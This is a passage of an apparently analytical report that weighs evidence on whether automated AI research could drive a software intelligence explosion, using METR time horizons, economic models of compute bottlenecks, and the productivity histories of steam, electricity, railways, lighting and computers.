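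There is no public list of all the tasks in AI research, so outsiders cannot count how many of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how fast the share is growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

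A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the AI can do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times are new to each problem, like a freelancer on the first day.

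To derive the task share from horizons, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the share of research hours in tasks longer than *T* falls as a power of *T* (a Pareto tail). With Tadepalli's estimated exponent of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

The assumption of a sharp cut-off is only roughly true. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length evidently affected whether it succeeded.

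The steepness is a bigger problem. Tadepalli estimated it from 96 tasks that professionals had completed. Only 15 of the tasks took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. Real research includes projects that take months, so the tail in METR's tasks may mostly reflect which tasks were practical for METR to time. Fitting the curve from one hour upward instead of four gives a steepness of 0.52, at which doubling the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work.

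Newer results make the mapping look too generous. METR's January 2026 task suite, which Tadepalli used, contained relatively few tasks that the latest models failed, and this made the estimates more sensitive to METR's choices of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models can now finish tasks of about one working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months.

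Tadepalli's formula implies that, at a 40-hour horizon, people do only about 4% of research hours. But METR also had models design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. AI probably cannot yet do 96% of AI research, even though its horizon on checkable tasks has reached 40 hours.

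Still, the explosion condition depends on how fast the human share shrinks, not on its present size, so an error in estimating the present share matters less than it seems. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, capability returns stay above 1 as long as the steepness is at least 0.38, meaning that each doubling of the horizon automates at least 23% of the remaining work. It is unknown whether this holds for work that needs judgment, because nobody has measured horizons for such work over several generations of models.

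### How close the conditions are to holding

The time horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and counts only that part, because an intelligence explosion has to work without additional hardware. That part is about 1.3 doublings a year, which halve the human share of research about 1.7 times a year. If the elasticity between research tasks is 0.61, a value from an economic model by the research organisation Epoch AI, the ceiling on output then doubles about 4.3 times a year. The research staff of AI companies doubles about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the growth rate of the ceiling by the growth rate of the staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

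Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times more efficient at a fixed task each year, or 1.33 doublings, while staff doubles the same 1.24 times. Efficiency returns are therefore 1.07, just above the threshold, and a fall of about 6% would bring them down to it.

The efficiency estimate is an average of four others. Half the weight is on the fall in the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli considers this the right thing to measure, but the data cover a small set of models over about a year and a half. The other half is based on the computing power needed to train language models or image classifiers to a fixed standard. Three of the four rates are between 2.5 and 3.2 times a year. The fourth is 1.1 times a year because it counts only improvements that work equally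 well for small and large training runs.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on published estimates. The capability condition held in 85% of draws, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on which published estimates went into the ranges.

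The ranking of the two conditions is more reliable than the 49%, but it depends on what counts as research effort. Companies have also been rapidly increasing their spending on experiments. If research effort includes the computing power for those experiments, it doubles about 1.66 times a year and efficiency returns drop to 0.8. Tadepalli treats this rate as the upper end of the range for research effort because the model doesn't include experiments.

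The main limitation Tadepalli acknowledges is that the model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and omits what they need to test ideas by training models. The growth rates also come from different periods, since the staff counts go back to late 2022 and the price data only to April 2024. There is no direct estimate of the elasticity between research tasks. And since the model always leaves some tasks to people, it does not apply to a company that automates research completely.

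Failing the test would not rule out faster progress either. Both conditions assume fixed hardware, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A company that keeps buying chips can run more AI researchers even if efficiency does not improve.

### Picking the low apples

In Tadepalli's long run, the number of AI researchers matters most. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that AI labour is abundant and that its limit is what it can reach. Possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly, and AI agents (systems that work through a task on their own) quickly pick everything up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is:

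λ · *e*^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ) · *e*^(−*h*)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, and *h* and *a* are human and agent effort, each multiplied by how fast it finds apples. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples. On an untouched tree, unlimited agent effort leaves 60%. If people have already picked half of the apples at every height, agents can bring the remainder down from 50% to 30%. In both cases the agents remove 40% of the remaining apples, which would take people the same amount of work. Running the agents again then adds nothing, because no apples are left within their reach.

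A company should therefore use agents first, while they are cheap and productive, and return to people once the agents' returns have fallen to the human level. People then make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Each generation of AI models produces a one-time jump, whereas in most other models of AI research a more capable AI permanently raises the rate of progress. The jumps may be hard to see because new AI models come out quickly, human discoveries give agents new things to improve, and AI also helps people with their research.

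The examples Cunningham and Shetty collected fit this pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and made training 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21% and is now widely used. Two typical AI contributions cut it by about 1% each.

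Cunningham and Shetty put the agents' reach in March 2026 at about one week of professional work in their introduction, but at about a month in a later passage, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence. They do not explain the difference. METR (2026) tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun in July and got a result closer to a week, or even less. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then had AI agents make six long attempts, in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variation, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress.

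METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement, and it was between $0 and $3,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of human work. Agents achieved more than people below the horizon and less above it. METR's setup was probably wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but the improvement curves flattened so sharply that lower costs would not have changed the horizon much. METR tested agents working alone, so the result does not measure what people can do with agents' help. Stronger models than those tested were available by December 2026.

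The flat curves also bear on Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the likely bottleneck. If a lack of AI researchers had been holding back progress in July, spending more on them would have helped. It did not, which suggests that the agents lacked reach, a limit closer to what Tadepalli calls capability. The two findings are compatible because efficiency is the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model only once AI does most of the research. In the worked example, ten times the compute made almost no difference when AI did 50% of the research, but a large difference when it did 90%.

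One-time jumps can also add up to an explosion if each generation of agents improves the next. In Cunningham and Shetty's dynamic version, agents grow taller by eating the apples they pick. Growth accelerates if there are enough apples just above their current reach that each doubling of the time horizon allows more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether there are enough depends on facts about algorithms that no one knows in advance. Pretraining probably has most of its apples high up, because it takes an expensive run to find out whether a change works. Agents are likely to do better with prompts and the software around a model, which are cheaper to test.

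### Whether experiments hold back everything else

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that AI researchers must run experiments to learn which ideas work, so a fixed number of chips limits progress however many researchers there are. They also argue that good ideas become harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last.

Epoch AI modelled the pace of AI progress with the production function that economists use for labour and capital, putting cognitive labour in place of workers and computing power in place of machines. If the two inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7, which would cap progress at five times today's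 speed. The cap is 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 100 times at 0.87.

Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists estimated these elasticities from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would raise cognitive labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and AI systems doing research might reorganise within days.

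Davidson also argues that computing power is the wrong input to hold fixed. Researchers need experiments, and an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson responds that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

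This is his best piece of evidence, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The number of researchers and total spending on AI also grew very quickly over the same years. If large experiments partly slowed research, one would expect steady progress with rapidly growing inputs. The evidence does show that large experiments are not a hard limit on progress.

Davidson relies most on his judgment that the implied top speeds are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given how much they could do with smaller experiments, better designs and early stopping. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, and believes that bottlenecks would matter little at first. That range is still wide, because with a thousand times as much cognitive labour, research would be about 10 times faster if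 σ is 0.83 and 32 times faster if σ is 1. With a hundred thousand times as much, it would be 20 times or 316 times faster.

His overall estimate is a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as a gain from software alone, in less than a year, equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute. This is much more demanding than Tadepalli's condition that progress keeps accelerating, so the two percentages are not comparable.

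Direct estimates for AI companies are inconclusive about whether research labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that the two were strong substitutes or near-perfect complements, depending on how they counted computing power. The history of algorithms gives more support to the sceptics. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular improvements, and found that efficiency rose roughly 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. If later improvements are similar, better algorithms would stop helping much once hardware stopped growing. But researchers had a growing supply of computing power in those years, so they looked for methods that used it. With a fixed supply, they might have found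 methods that suit small runs.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to know the exact role of each input. They follow the loop from better algorithms to more capable models and from those models back to better algorithms, and ask how much of a 1% improvement survives the trip. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

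(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1, close to Tadepalli's 1.07. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, if it helps as much as doubling training compute. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

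Hardly any data exist on that last step, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If the benefit was zero at the start, productivity doubled every eight points, or grew about 9% per point. On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to reach the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity over the same 16 points.

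The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low for that period. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that these engineers did too. Faster engineering also speeds up only part of research. But the estimate averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest points may have been worth more than 9% each. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

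This result looks more pessimistic than Tadepalli's, even though both papers use the same return to research, because they describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research effort responds to better AI today, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's efficiency returns apply when AI supplies nearly all of the effort, so doubling effective compute doubles research effort. A loop with half the necessary strength now could therefore reach the threshold as automation spreads, though with a return to research of about 1 it would only just reach it.

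The loop could also weaken again. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process while another stays the same. If the total compute is the sum of what the two parts use, the unimproved part soon accounts for nearly all of it, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can only get twice as fast. But more capable models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data, and this economic loop strengthens the research loop. In a later note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the nine economists on the paper, wrote that no argument for a bottleneck had overwhelming evidence, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

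An acceleration could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. Results in algorithm research are fairly easy to check, and AI companies have had much success training models on work of that kind. The feedback loop only requires models to be good at such work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these abilities is more likely in the near term than one in the broad abilities that matter to most of the economy. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry, while improving slowly at work with unclear goals. Narrow progress might still lead to broader abilities. For example, a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples while in use, which would help with almost any kind of work.

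## Steam, electricity and computers: what earlier technologies show

Models of economic growth and of AI research need inputs that a few years of data can't supply, such as how quickly firms reorganise around a new machine. Records of steam engines, railways, electric motors, lamps and computers span decades. They provide evidence on whether a technology first sped up old work or made new work possible, when the largest gains came, and whether people at the time could have predicted them.

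Economists class most of these inventions as general-purpose technologies, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described in a 1995 paper as technologies that spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. One of their examples was the electric motor, which cut manufacturers' energy bills and let them design better factories. Other technologies that follow the same path will look like efficiency multipliers at first, even if they later make new things possible.

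### Electric motors in old factories

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine in a factory. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even if only one machine was working. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the reports of engineers and factory owners to trace how electric motors replaced this system between 1880 and 1930.

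Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, and for years most owners simply put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Large steam engines were already fairly efficient, so an owner who had one gained little by switching. *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth 1993) argues that electric drives had a chance in these factories only if they could do something steam could not easily do.

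In the 1890s some factory owners replaced the long shafts with many short ones, each with its own motor and driving one group of machines. They could then switch off idle departments, and typically saved 20% to 25% of their coal. But fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so they saved at most 0.75% of the total.

The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. They could then place machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less handling. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up heavy shafting. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor who had also co-founded a company that made electric motors, summarised reports from factories that output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Crocker had a commercial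 interest in electric drive, but customers agreed with him. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed it even if it had used several times as much power.

These gains took about two more decades to reach the national statistics. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Factory owners had not wanted to scrap buildings that still worked, and electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after 1914. In the 1920s, owners built new factories around electric power, often on a single floor.

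David and Wright attribute the surge to both electrification and changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages rose to 50% to 70% above their level of a decade earlier, and firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, which supports a large role for electricity but does not separate its effect from that of the labor market changes.

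The redesigned factories still made cloth and locomotives, so for their customers electricity was an efficiency multiplier. For the manufacturers it was also a new capability, because no reasonable amount of money would have bought the new layout in a factory full of shafts. By 1901, anyone who talked to owners of redesigned factories could have learned that the layout mattered more than saving coal, but productivity statistics showed little of this before the 1920s. Even so, most engineers in the 1890s advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines, and in 1926 some engineers still defended driving machines in groups.

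### Steam before and after 1830

Steam took even longer. Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) estimates steam's effect on Britain with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. Additional steam engines count in proportion to the share of national income that their owners earn from them. Cheaper steam power counts as the saving on the power in use, as a share of GDP. Adjusted for inflation, one horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. On the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth over those 40 years.

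The table gives Crafts's totals for steam, including railways. It also gives comparable figures for American computers, software and telecommunications equipment, which he derived from work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points a year added to labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
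| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and telecommunications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain still got as much power from water wheels as from steam. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester mill the same in 1830 as in 1800. Steam power became much cheaper once engineers built reliable high-pressure boilers, which cut the coal needed per horsepower-hour from about 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine to 5 pounds in the middle of the century.

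Railways account for 0.26 of steam's contribution of 0.38 percentage points in 1850–70, so steam contributed most after engineers had found a use for it that did not exist in Watt's time. In its early decades, steam mostly did the work of water wheels, and inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other power sources. Crafts leaves out side effects, such as the benefits of factories clustering together. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards, in which case the gains from steam came even later.

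Steam became a new capability gradually, as Britain used more power. In 1907 steam supplied 9.7 million horsepower there and water supplied 178,000. Water had supplied no more than 230,000 in any earlier year that Crafts lists. Water wheels could have replaced the few steam engines of 1800 at some extra cost, but they could not have run the industry of 1907 at any realistic price.

### Railways as cheaper transport

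In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much Americans would have lost in 1890 without railways. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) reviews his method. Fogel calculated the extra cost of moving the goods that railways carried that year between the same places by water and wagon, and called it the social saving. This measure treats railways purely as cheaper transport and equals the upper limit in Cunningham and Whitfill's formula for the value of a cheaper task. An upper limit suited Fogel because he wanted to show that railways were not indispensable. Even this generous estimate was no more than 4.7% of national output.

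Before Fogel, historians had taken the importance of railways as self-evident because railways were everywhere. He pointed out that if railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, all shippers would have switched, but the country would have gained very little. For the same reason, the number of people who use AI is weak evidence of how much they gain from it.

The estimated saving from railways depends heavily on what transport people would have used instead. Canals already served the main American routes, and Fogel used detailed maps to work out where engineers could have dug another 5,000 miles. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have been more than a third of national income. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, range from about 20% to 40%. Albert Fishlow's estimate for American railways was about twice Fogel's.

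For passenger travel, the social saving is much larger than the actual gain to passengers. Rail travel in England and Wales in 1865 cost at most an eighth as much as travel by stagecoach had, and people travelled far more as a result. On one estimate of how strongly they responded to price, the social saving was 4.5 times the actual gain.

Some American land was worth farming only because a railway ran nearby. Moving its crops by wagon would have cost more than the crops were worth, so by the reservation price test the railway gave those farmers a new capability. The railway's value to them was at most the value of their crops, and Fogel adjusted some of his estimates to allow for this. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that extra canals would have made up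 only 13% of the loss.

The calculation can also be too low, because it counts only what shippers saved and leaves out what cheap transport did for other businesses. For example, the mail-order company Sears had a 786-page catalogue by 1897. It could buy, store and sell on that scale only because it could send goods quickly and reliably to customers all over the country, which canals could not have done as well.

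Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used manufacturing census records to estimate part of this missing benefit. Manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue, perhaps because they charged high mark-ups or could not borrow enough to expand. An extra dollar of spending would therefore have produced about $1.25 worth of goods, so the country gained whenever factories expanded. Railways led factories to expand by bringing more customers, workers and materials within reach.

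Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railways, on top of a 2.7% loss from costlier transport, a figure they take from Fogel. If fewer people would have settled in the United States without railways, the loss rises to 27%, partly because the country would have been smaller. The 5.5% does not depend on new kinds of goods. Counties with better access to markets generally expanded, without shifting systematically from some industries to others. An efficiency multiplier can therefore be worth three times what it saves its users directly, if it leads other businesses to do more of what they already do.

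The Gradient's sceptical essay on AI uses Fogel's result as a precedent, arguing that railways did little for growth because they were only slightly better than canals and roads, and that many uses of language models look similar. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimates weaken the precedent, but they do not imply that railways caused explosive growth. Spread over the 60 years before 1890, a loss of 8.2% amounts to about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year, and a loss of 27% to about 0.5.

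### The price of light

In 1996 the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light instead of the prices of candles, lamps and fuel. Around 1800 it cost more than five hours' pay to get 1,000 lumen-hours of light from tallow candles. An old 60-watt bulb gives about that much in an hour and a quarter. By 1992 the same light cost less than a second's pay. Standard price indexes had captured almost none of this fall, and Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the change in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand.

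The error arises when a new product replaces an old one. Statisticians follow the price of candles, then of kerosene, then of electricity, and join the series so that each switch counts as no change in price. But each new source gave far more light for the money. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes a similar problem with modern goods. Statisticians often wait to add a new product until it has a substantial share of its market, and by then the steepest fall in its price is usually over.

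Better methods of measuring prices make a large difference. American statisticians estimated computer prices from features such as speed, while Britain kept to traditional methods. Crafts reports that between 1979 and 1989, computer prices fell 7.3 percentage points a year faster in the American statistics than in the British ones.

At the candle prices of 1800, as much light as a 60-watt bulb gives in three hours would have cost about 13 hours' pay. Bright evenings at home were therefore a new capability for ordinary workers, though rich households could already buy them. Estimates of the value of such changes depend heavily on the measure used. An analysis of new consumer goods between 1800 and 2000, summarised by SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes innovation, put the growth of economic welfare at anywhere from 1.5% to 10% a year. Some innovations hardly affect output because they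 let people get more satisfaction from each dollar they spend. *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2018) extended growth accounting to include them.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in American total factor productivity fell from about 1.4% a year in 1929–66 to 0.04% in 1966–89. Some economists blamed the statistics, others thought people had oversold computers, and others expected the gains to take decades. David, who had compared computers with the dynamo (the electric generator) since 1990, favored the last explanation but saw some truth in all three.

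He also checked how much of the slowdown in output per hour could be explained by measurement error. Output is hard to measure in construction, finance and most services, and these industries had been growing relative to the rest of the economy. Even on extreme assumptions about how badly statisticians measured them, the shift toward these industries accounted for only 12% of the slowdown. Price indexes had probably overstated inflation before 1966 too, so that error probably doesn't explain why growth slowed afterward.

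Crafts thinks the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers. The table above shows that computers and related equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour in 1974–90. That was half of the total growth and almost twice steam's contribution at its peak. Computers were therefore already contributing a good deal when Solow made his remark, and total growth was low for other reasons.

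In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formally explained why the gains from a general-purpose technology appear late, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts such a technology also has to redesign its processes and train its staff, and national accounts miss much of the value of this investment. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a day, then assigns ten of them to redesign its work. Its measured productivity falls by 10%. If all 100 later return to production and make 130 units, measured productivity rises by 44% from its low point, although output is only 30% higher than at the start. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low early on and too high later. After correcting for this kind of investment related to computer hardware and software, the three economists estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about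 16% above the official level.

The J-curve is easy to misuse, because productivity figures would be poor before a boom but also if firms were wasting their money. David warned that firms in such a transition spend heavily on projects they later abandon. Evidence from inside firms is a better guide, especially evidence on whether firms that have finished reorganising now produce more. Crocker had evidence of this kind in 1901.

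### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare generative AI with earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading, but once most workplaces had good lighting, growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo led to further inventions and kept improving, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The compound microscope made research itself more productive, which can raise growth for a very long time. After looking at adoption, patents, companies' earnings calls and the topics of people's queries, Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They still expect the gains to take a long time, because economies have historically been slow to integrate revolutionary technologies.

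All three comparisons involve both faster work and new kinds of work. The light bulb improved ordinary work, but demand for lighting also led companies to build central power stations. Electricity replaced steam in existing factories, and later made it possible to produce hydrogen by electrolysis and manufacture computer chips. Baily and colleagues describe the microscope as making research more efficient, but before it existed, no amount of spending would have let anyone see a bacterium.

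The same ambiguity affects their evidence about AI. A chatbot that helps a chemist read papers faster is a multiplier, whereas one that finds a compound chemists would not have found is closer to a new capability, like the microscope. Data on how often researchers use AI don't show which of these it is providing.

### Whether history sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will spread much as electricity did. Both that essay and *What will be left for us to work on?* predict large effects, but over decades, because organisations change slowly. The Gradient, like Jones, points to the steadiness of past growth, noting that the trend in income per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year.

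Critics at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that AI is not normal in this sense. They argued that professionals had begun to use chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions' approval, and that if AI speeds up its own development, it need not follow the timetable of earlier inventions.

The reasons for the earlier delays are a better guide to AI than the length of the delays. Factory owners waited for cheap power and did not want to tear down good buildings, whereas AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. The critics are right that access to AI is spreading unusually fast. By late 1886, three years after a motor probably first drove factory machinery, a leading American maker had 250 motors in use. Rivaton's *Who will solve the AI productivity puzzle?* reports Gallup figures showing that by 2026 almost half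 of American adults used AI tools at work at least a few times a year.

Rivaton argues that unless managers can redesign a firm's work, AI only saves individuals time without changing what the firm produces. OpenAI and Anthropic have started consulting businesses to help medium-sized companies with this redesign, reportedly raising about $5.5 billion between them. Several Chinese local governments have instead subsidised people who run one-person companies with AI agents. Starting new companies is more like the 1920s, when manufacturers gained most by building new factories, though Rivaton warns that many of these small ventures could fail.

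The long delays for steam and electricity are not a general rule, because a company that builds its operations around a new method can move quickly. Ford cut the price of its Model T from $960 to $360 between 1909 and 1916, largely thanks to the production line. Leunig calculates that this one process at one company produced a social saving of about 1% of American GDP by 1916. British steam engines were worth only about 0.2% of GDP in 1800, three decades after Watt's patent.

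Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI research itself. Hospitals, courts and building firms may take decades to change, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and they can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. AI could therefore speed up its own development before the rest of the economy adapts, whereas electric motors could not design better motors. The historical delays become relevant again when a discovery has to be turned into a drug or a power station.

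### American productivity in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. This is ordinary compared with growth of about 3.1% a year in 1950–72, 1.5% in 1991–95, and 2.4% in 1996–2001, when computers were contributing most.

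The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, partly because of investment in AI (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). One quarter's growth does not contradict The Gradient's 3% ceiling, which concerns the long-run trend in income per person. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

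British railways also began with heavy investment. In 1830–50, growth in railway capital added 0.14 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, while improvements in railway efficiency added only 0.02. In the next two decades, efficiency improvements added 0.14. The comparison is loose, because Crafts measures the services of railways already built and Furman measures the effect of construction spending. But an investment boom with few productivity gains is not evidence that the gains will never come.

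A rough calculation suggests that AI might have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Korinek and colleagues estimated that people used AI for about 1.4% of all human work in mid-2026. If it saves 26% of the cost of that work, as in their modest scenario for 2030, the total saving is a little under 0.4% of labour costs, or about 0.1% for each year since the release. That is far more than steam contributed before 1830 and about a quarter of what it contributed at its peak. Productivity growth varies by much more than 0.1 points from one quarter to the next, so an effect of this size would not be visible in the national figures. Those figures are strong evidence only against a boom that has already arrived.

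### A short list of successes

Crafts counts about 80 years between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on productivity, and about 40 between the first commercial power stations and electricity's main effect. These starting points mark different stages of development. Thomas Newcomen had built a working steam engine in 1712, and Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind the dynamo in 1831. Counting from those dates, the delays are about 140 and 90 years. AI has no obvious starting date either. A 40-year delay that began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name, would have ended in 1996, and one that began with ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in 2062.

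Economists have studied these technologies because they succeeded. One list of general-purpose technologies includes the waterwheel, lasers and the internet, and David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Inventions that looked just as promising and then stalled rarely appear on such lists. In 1954 optimists expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but The Gradient notes that its share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s. A forecaster who studies only the successes will take a slow start as a sign of large gains to come, although failed technologies often start slowly too.

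## What companies' hiring and spending reveal

Companies decide every month whom to hire, how many chips to rent and how much to pay for AI tools. Their decisions are evidence about whether AI will be one of the successes, which the history of earlier technologies cannot settle. An economist can treat these choices as revealed preference and infer what the companies lack. AI companies' choices matter most, because Newman's two scenarios differ on how far AI speeds up its own development.

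### The hiring argument

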